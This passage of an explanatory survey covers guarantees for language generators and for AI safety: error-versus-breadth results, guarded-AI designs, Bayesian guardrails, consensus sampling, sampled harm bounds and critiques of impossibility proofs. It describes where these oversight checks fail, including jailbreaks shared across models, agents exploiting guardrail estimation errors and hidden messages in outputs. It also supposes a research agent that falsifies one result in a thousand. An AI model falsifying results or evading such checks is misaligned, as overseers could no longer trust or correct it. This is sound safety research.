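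With N candidates, the generator provably makes at most log2 N mistakes, rounded down, which is nine for a thousand candidates. It gives each candidate an initial weight of 1 and outputs the string for which the candidates containing it have the largest total weight. After seeing the adversary's next string, the generator drops the candidates that lack that string and doubles the weight of any remaining candidate that lacks the string it had output. The total weight never rises above N, but each mistake doubles the weight of K, so there can be at most log2 N mistakes.

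If the generator may abstain, like the classifiers that answer "I don't know", it can avoid all mistakes on a finite collection. Let d be the largest finite number of strings that any group of candidates has in common. The generator abstains until the adversary has listed d+1 different strings. The candidates that still fit must then share infinitely many strings, and the generator can output those without risk. This guarantee is absolute, provided K is one of the candidates. With the languages that each exclude finitely many strings, the generator would have to abstain forever, because the candidates that still fit always share only the strings already listed.

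### Errors that become rare but never stop

Several papers from 2026 allow the generator to keep making errors forever, as long as the fraction of outputs that are errors tends to zero. The difference between these generators and ones that eventually stop making errors is the closest counterpart in text generation to the gap between C and C0.

For some collections of languages, no generator can guarantee that it will eventually stop making errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* constructs one from a tree in which every point has two branches. A point at depth d holds d strings, and each language consists of all the strings along one infinite path from the root. When the adversary lists a string from the target language K, the generator outputs another string from the same point, which is therefore also in K. It only has to guess when the adversary has used up a point. Using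 up 100 points takes at least 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 strings, so at most 2% of the first 5,050 outputs can be wrong, and this limit keeps falling as the adversary lists more strings. But each time a point runs out, the adversary can take the branch that the generator did not guess, so the generator never stops making errors.

A collection like this must be uncountable, since Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm handles every countable one. For countable collections, allowing extra errors can only increase breadth. If the adversary eventually lists all of K, the extra errors don't raise the guaranteed density, because 1/2 is already possible without them and competition with the adversary for strings rules out anything higher.

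The adversary may instead leave most of K unlisted, much as training data contain only some of the texts that people could correctly write. Kleinberg and Wei showed that if the adversary lists a share α of K, a generator that eventually stops making errors can guarantee a density of α/2, and no more. Some candidates may contain all the listed strings and little else, so to avoid errors the generator has to stay close to what it has seen, where it must again output strings before the adversary lists them.

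Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, add occasional *exploration* rounds, for example rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, in which the generator ignores what it has learned and outputs the next unused string from a list of all possible strings. Many of these outputs are wrong, but only 19 of the first million rounds are exploration rounds. Eventually they produce every string of K that the adversary never lists, so the density is at least 1 − α if the listed share settles at α. With α at 10%, the guarantee rises from 5% to 90%. Strauss and colleagues also prove a general bound of max(1 − β, α/3), where α and β are the lowest and highest levels to which the listed share keeps returning. For one family of collections, Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Flood and Harvest*, prove that the exact optimum is 1 − α/2, or 95% when α is 10%,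 which means the generator gets everything the adversary leaves out and half of the rest.

These figures count a string no matter how late the generator outputs it. If the generator explores only in rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on, its hundredth exploratory output comes in round 2^100, too late for anyone to use.

*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) sets deadlines for the generator. The string with rank i in the permitted set K counts only if the generator outputs it by round D(i). The paper proves that for some countable collections of candidate sets, a generator that eventually stops making errors outputs only a density-zero subset of K on time, however generous the deadlines are. For example, let the candidates be the set of all positive integers and, for each j, the set of powers of 2 together with the numbers up to j. While the adversary lists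 only powers of 2 and a few small numbers, a cautious generator has to keep to the powers of 2. The adversary waits until the deadlines for a vast number of other integers have passed, lists one more small number, and waits again. In the end K is the set of all positive integers, but the generator has met almost none of their deadlines.

With errors at a vanishing rate, the generator can achieve a density of 1/2 for any deadlines that grow faster than in proportion to rank, provided it makes enough errors. If string i is due by round i², the number of errors in the first t rounds must grow at least as fast as √t, or roughly a thousand errors in the first million rounds. Any faster growth is enough. If deadlines grow only in proportion to rank, the density can be zero even with a vanishing rate of errors.

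The table shows the breadth that a generator can guarantee for every countable collection:

| Conditions | Errors eventually stop | Errors become rare but continue |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary lists all of K | 50% | 50% |
| Adversary lists 10% of K | 5% | at least 90% |
| Adversary lists 10% of K, some repeats allowed | at least 10% | 100% |
| Adversary lists all of K, string i due by round i² | 0% | 50% |

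As with C0 and C, the gap can be anywhere from zero to the full amount. The third row comes from Strauss and colleagues, who let a fixed share of outputs, however small, repeat strings the adversary has already listed, which removes the race to output strings before the adversary lists them.

Allowing a generator more errors does not always increase its breadth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* describes an uncountable collection for which no generator can guarantee a density above zero at any error rate, although a generator can generate from it with finitely many errors. The paper leaves open whether errors can raise the density for some collection when the adversary lists all of K and there are no deadlines.

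These results count all errors the same. A generator that explores at random will eventually output every string it hasn't yet used, including the most dangerous ones, so a vanishing error rate gives little protection if a single string could do serious harm. Exploration is safer if a program can recognise the dangerous errors. *Flood and Harvest*, by Li and colleagues, studies a generator of mathematics whose outputs may be false, true but trivial, or valuable. A proof checker rules out exactly the false ones, but it can't separate the valuable statements from the trivial ones. For any countable collection, a generator with the checker can cover every valuable statement not yet on the adversary's list without ever asserting a false one. This is impossible for some collections if the generator has no checker. The generator with the checker still makes infinitely many errors when it explores,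 but they are all true but trivial statements.

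## Guarantees and impossibility claims for present AI systems

A proof checker can stop a system that generates mathematics from ever asserting a falsehood, but no comparable check exists for most of what chatbots and AI agents do. Most guarantees for these systems are upper limits on a probability. They differ in which probability they limit and in the assumptions they depend on.

### Proofs about a model of the world

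*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of designs with three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are unacceptable, and a *verifier* checks that the system meets the specification in the world model. This check can produce a proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or a guarantee that holds only in the long run. The world model may omit much of the world but should include every future effect that matters to the specification.

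The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme to develop such methods. It originally hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". The programme's director, Nora Ammann, set out a new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, because AI had advanced faster than expected and a timely international consensus had become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It will start with cybersecurity. According to ARIA (2025), the US defence research agency DARPA showed a decade ago that formal verification can make software meaningfully secure. These guarantees now mostly concern what AI systems produce, such as code, rather than the systems themselves.

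Ammann notes that as machines take over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to audit. One type of specification under study limits the probability of harm relative to what it would be if the AI did nothing. This avoids requiring impossible guarantees, such as that a power grid will never have a blackout, since the grid can fail even if its AI controller does nothing.

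### The most cautious plausible theory

Nobody knows which world model is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote might overrule that member, but the highest harm probability that any member predicts can't be lower than the correct one.

The guardrail gives each theory a prior weight and updates the weights as data come in. It shortlists every theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all the more probable ones. It rejects an action if any shortlisted theory predicts a probability of harm above a threshold. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1−δ the true theory stays on the shortlist at every step.

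The proof uses the fact that, when the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of that theory's weight never rises on average. The chance that this reciprocal ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ, so the true theory's weight stays at or above δ times its starting value with probability at least 1−δ. The weights of all the theories add up to 1, so any theory with a weight above α makes the shortlist.

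Bengio and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent that chooses among ten actions at each of up to 25 steps. Ten hidden binary digits determine the average rewards, which gives 1,024 equally likely theories, and an unusually high reward causes an explosion that ends the episode. For 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, but the guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to zero. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected any, and the agent often caused an explosion.

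No choice of α gives an absolute guarantee, because the rewards have normally distributed noise and every action has some chance of causing an explosion. The risk also accumulates over steps. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps is 93%.

The theorem assumes that the true theory has a prior weight above zero and that the guardrail can calculate all the weights. A practical system would have to estimate them with a neural network, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from exploiting errors in the estimates.

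### Agreement between models

An image can carry a secret message that no inspection can reveal, so inspecting outputs cannot catch every harm. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) instead compares the probabilities that several models assign to the same output, because a model that hides a message in an image gives that image a much higher probability than other models do.

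Suppose that at least s of k models are safe, but nobody knows which. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random, draws an output from it and computes that output's probability under every model. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it accepts no output in R rounds, it abstains.

For example, suppose at least two of three models are safe, and the third model gives a harmful output probability 0.5 while the other two give it 10^-12. The algorithm will often draw this output, but will accept it only about six of every trillion times it draws it.

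Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output from their algorithm is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This holds for any definition of "unsafe", even one that nobody has written down. If those s models never produce a particular output, neither does the algorithm, but it can't reduce a nonzero probability to exactly zero.

The drawback is that the algorithm sometimes abstains, with probability (1−Z)^R after R rounds. Z measures how much the models agree, and is the average of the s lowest probabilities for each output, summed over all outputs. If Z is 0.01, the algorithm abstains 37% of the time after 100 rounds. Allowing 500 rounds cuts this to 0.7%, but the risk can then be almost 100 times the safe models' average. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may agree very little. The method also offers little protection against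 a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training) that works on most of the models.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the algorithm so that it never abstains. It assumes that safe models outnumber unsafe ones and excludes models it identifies as unsafe for a task. Kalai and colleagues proved that their trade-off between worst-case risk and abstention is optimal, so a method without abstention must accept more risk or rely on additional information.

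*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) calculates the minimum share of cases on which any method must abstain to meet a given error rate. Suppose a model would be wrong 10% of the time if it always answered. If the system answers a share p of cases with an error rate of at most α, the answered cases contribute at most αp to the 10%, and the others at most 1−p. The system must therefore abstain on at least (0.1−α)/(1−α) of cases, which is 9.1% for an error rate of 1% and 10% for an error rate of zero. If a system could identify its own mistakes, going from 1% to zero would reduce coverage by less than one percentage point. Any further loss of coverage arises because real systems can't identify which answers are wrong.

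### What samples can prove

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* bounds the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The upper bound comes from sampling. If none of n independent answers is harmful, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). The researchers allowed only 1,000 tokens per test, and none of the sampled answers was harmful. For the model Phi-4, the upper bound was usually 26.4%, which corresponds to 12 harmless answers. The lowest in any test was 3.8%, which corresponds to about 95.

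The lower bound on the probability of harm doesn't depend on random sampling. The method treats all possible answers as a tree in which each branch is a token with a known probability. When a partial answer is already harmful, the method adds the probability of reaching it to a running total, which cannot exceed the true probability of harm. Patterns in the model's internal activations guide the search towards harmful branches. If they guide it poorly, the bound is lower but still valid.

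When asked for the best ways to rob a bank, Llama 3.2 3B gave no harmful answers in the samples. In one setting, the upper bound on the probability of a harmful answer was 10%, but the tree search proved that the probability was at least 1.3 × 10^-6. For Phi-4, some of the lower bounds were around 10^-34, which is negligible in practice but still rules out an absolute guarantee. These proofs depend on what counts as harmful. In the Phi-4 test, an answer counted as harmful if it named any of three acids, including acetic acid, which is found in vinegar.

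Even with better sampling, harmless samples can never prove that the probability of a harmful output is zero. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses unsafe versions of a model to estimate the probability of rare harms from fewer samples, but these estimates are not guaranteed bounds.

### "Almost surely" safe

In probability theory, an event happens *almost surely* if its probability is exactly one. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase to mean "a probability approaching one", which would be only a vanishing-error guarantee. The paper's method, InferenceGuard, leaves the model unchanged and searches among possible continuations of its text. A cost function assigns a safety cost to each piece of text, and each answer has a fixed budget. In the theory, exceeding the budget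 carries an infinite penalty.

The theorem is stronger than this definition suggests. Any nonzero chance of an infinite penalty makes the expected penalty infinite, so a policy with a finite expected penalty stays within budget with probability one. But this guarantee applies to an ideal policy. The working version replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one, samples a limited number of continuations, and may use a small trained network to predict which of them will stay within budget. The theorem also does not show that the cost function measures harm correctly.

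Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on 3,400 prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. They counted an answer as safe if a learned cost model gave it a total cost of at most 10. With InferenceGuard, the safety rate was 91.04% for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, which had been trained for safety. Roughly 305 of Alpaca-7B's answers exceeded the limit. The test measures the same kind of cost that InferenceGuard is designed to control, so it can't reveal harms that the cost model misses. Ji and colleagues left jailbreaks for future work.

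| Guarantee | What it limits | What it assumes | Can the limit be exactly zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* | Violations of a written specification | The world model covers every relevant effect | Yes, within the world model |
| Bengio and colleagues | Probability of harm from an action, with confidence 1−δ | The true theory has some prior weight | Only if no shortlisted theory allows harm |
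| Kalai and colleagues | Risk for one prompt, relative to the safest models | Enough of the models are safe, and they agree often enough to answer | Only if the safest models have zero risk |
| *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (upper bound) | Probability of a harmful answer to one prompt, with 95% confidence | Independent samples and a correct test for harm | No |
| Ji and colleagues | Total safety cost of an answer | A correct cost function and an ideal policy | In the theorem, but not in the working version |

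### How small is small enough

If a system fails independently with probability p on each output, the chance of at least one failure in N outputs is 1 − (1−p)^N, or about 1 − e^(−pN) when p is small. For a billion outputs, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, this gives the earlier figure of 63%. To keep the chance below 1% over the same number of outputs, p must be at most about 10^-11.

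*The Alignment Trap* calculates that an AI making 1,000 decisions per second, with one failure per billion decisions, would fail every 11.6 days on average. If failures aren't independent, the average rate stays the same, but failures may cluster, for example when a working jailbreak spreads online.

Testing can't easily confirm such low rates. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1−p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n trials without a failure give an upper bound on p of about 3/n with 95% confidence.

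| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Average failures per billion outputs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,400 | 1 in 1,100 | 880,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |
| 300 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 0.01 |

InferenceGuard's perfect score on Beaver supports at most the claim in the first row. Even that claim holds only if future prompts resemble the test prompts, which they won't if an attacker chooses them.

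A failure rate far above one in a billion can be acceptable if each failure does little damage. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) use this argument in *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They argue that training through debate could make the agent mostly honest, which would be enough in a setting that tolerates some errors. If the agent falsifies one result in a thousand, its colleagues may waste some work before they notice. The argument doesn't extend to instructions for making a nerve agent, because a single answer could cause deaths.

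### Testing every case

Testing can establish zero errors if it covers every possible case and the system always gives the same answer to the same input. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Ryoma Sato, January 2026) takes this approach with small problems. GPT-5.2's horizon, the largest problem size up to which it made no errors, was 126 for multiplication, meaning it got all 15,876 products of numbers up to 126 right. When asked whether a binary string has an odd or even number of 1s, it was right for every string of up to four digits but wrong for 11000. For deciding whether brackets balance, its horizon was ten characters. It failed on a string of eleven, which cannot balance because its length is odd.

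Testing every case finds errors that are easy to miss in an average score. Qwen2.5-72B got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but its zero-error horizon, the largest n for which it got every product up to n × n right, was only 42.

Even within the horizon, the guarantee covers only one wording of the prompt and a decoder that always picks the most likely token. With one wording, the smaller Qwen2.5-3B made no mistakes up to size 15, but with another it made a mistake at size 13. Testing every case also quickly becomes infeasible, because there are 30 binary strings of up to four digits but more than two trillion of up to forty. Sato notes that an agent that passes its sums to a calculator could have an infinite horizon, but only if it always uses the calculator and copies the result correctly.

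### The measure-zero argument

Some researchers argue that no amount of testing or proof can make advanced AI safe. In *The Alignment Trap*, Jasper Yao presents a theorem that safe parameter settings for a neural network have *measure zero* among all possible settings. A set of measure zero takes up no volume, just as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper, so a random choice would almost never land in it.

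The proof gives each network a safety margin and calls the network robustly safe if its margin is at least ε. It then claims that an arbitrarily small change to the parameters can push any safe network's margin below ε. But the proof also says that the margin changes continuously with the parameters, which contradicts this claim. If ε is 0.1 and a network's margin is 0.2, all sufficiently small changes leave the margin above 0.1. The network is therefore surrounded by other safe networks, and together they do take up volume. (Scrivens's proof-based gate uses the same fact to accept small changes.)

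The last step of the proof fails too. Even if there were an unsafe network arbitrarily close to every safe one, the safe ones could still fill almost all the volume. In the same way, every interval of the number line contains fractions, but the fractions take up no length.

Yao also generated 50,000 random policies and found that 0.372% of them, about one in 270, had a hazard probability below 0.01. He presents this as support for the theorem, but safe policies were only rare in this test, not vanishingly rare.

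Even a correct proof that safe parameter settings have measure zero would not show that engineers can't build a safe system, because engineers don't choose parameters at random. The networks in which one particular weight is zero form a set of measure zero, but an engineer can build one by setting that weight to zero. Computers store parameters with limited precision, so all the networks they can run also form a set of measure zero. A mask on the output can give a forbidden string probability zero whatever the network's parameters are.

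Yao could reply that masks block only what someone has thought to list. He argues that developers use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules of good behaviour, so they can't list all the rules of safety either. This is a serious difficulty in specifying harm, but it doesn't depend on the volume of the safe set.

Yao also argues that accepting a small error rate doesn't make a system easier to check, because the problem stays coNP-complete. It is then as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is true in every case, which probably takes exponential time in general. But his proof covers only error rates below 2^-m, where m is the number of yes-or-no inputs. At an error rate of one in a billion, it covers systems with at most 29 inputs, and a computer can test all of their roughly 537 million possible cases. For larger systems, three billion random trials without an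 error would support an error rate of at most one in a billion with 95% confidence. Checking for exactly zero errors remains hard in the worst case, although designers can choose systems that are easier to check.

### The entropy argument

*What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) argues that no specification can fully capture harm. Let O be the true label of a case, harmful or harmless, and let I be the specification. The theorem states that the mutual information I(O;I) is always less than H(O), the total uncertainty about the label. Young reasons that harm is external to the specification and so contains information the specification lacks.

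The mutual information I(O;I) is less than H(O) exactly when the specification leaves some labels undecided. The premise that harm always contains information missing from the specification is equivalent to this, so the proof assumes its conclusion. A later paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025), also cites the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing data can't add information. But this shows only that I(O;I) is at most H(O), not that it is strictly less.

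A specification can fully capture something external to it. For example, the law sets the minimum age for buying alcohol, and a shop's software can contain the same number. If the only harm in question is a sale to someone under that age, and the software has each customer's correct age, then its specification fully captures the harm. Young acknowledges that critics could challenge the assumptions about external reference.

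The premise is much more plausible for harm in general, which depends on context and on disputed values. But an incomplete specification can still prevent every harmful output, as the no-miss rule shows. Young proposes I(O;I)/H(O) as a measure of safety, where lower values mean more danger. Suppose half of all cases are harmful. One specification passes half of the harmless cases and blocks everything else. Another labels 99% of both harmful and harmless cases correctly. The second scores 0.92 although it misses one harmful case in a hundred, while the first scores only 0.31 despite blocking every harmful case. The ratio measures how well a specification predicts the labels, so wrongly blocking harmless cases also lowers the safety score.

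A system can't always avoid harm by refusing to act. Young describes a medical system that must choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and treating one with severe injuries. People disagree about which choice does less harm, and refusing to choose harms all six. No specification can avoid everything that someone would call harmful in this case, so an absolute guarantee would first require people to agree on what counts as harm.

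Young proposes limiting what a machine can physically do, such as its speed, force and reach, with hardware that works regardless of the software. A circuit breaker, for example, responds only to the current. Such a limit can rule out blows above a certain force without requiring a definition of harm, but it has no effect on what a chatbot writes.
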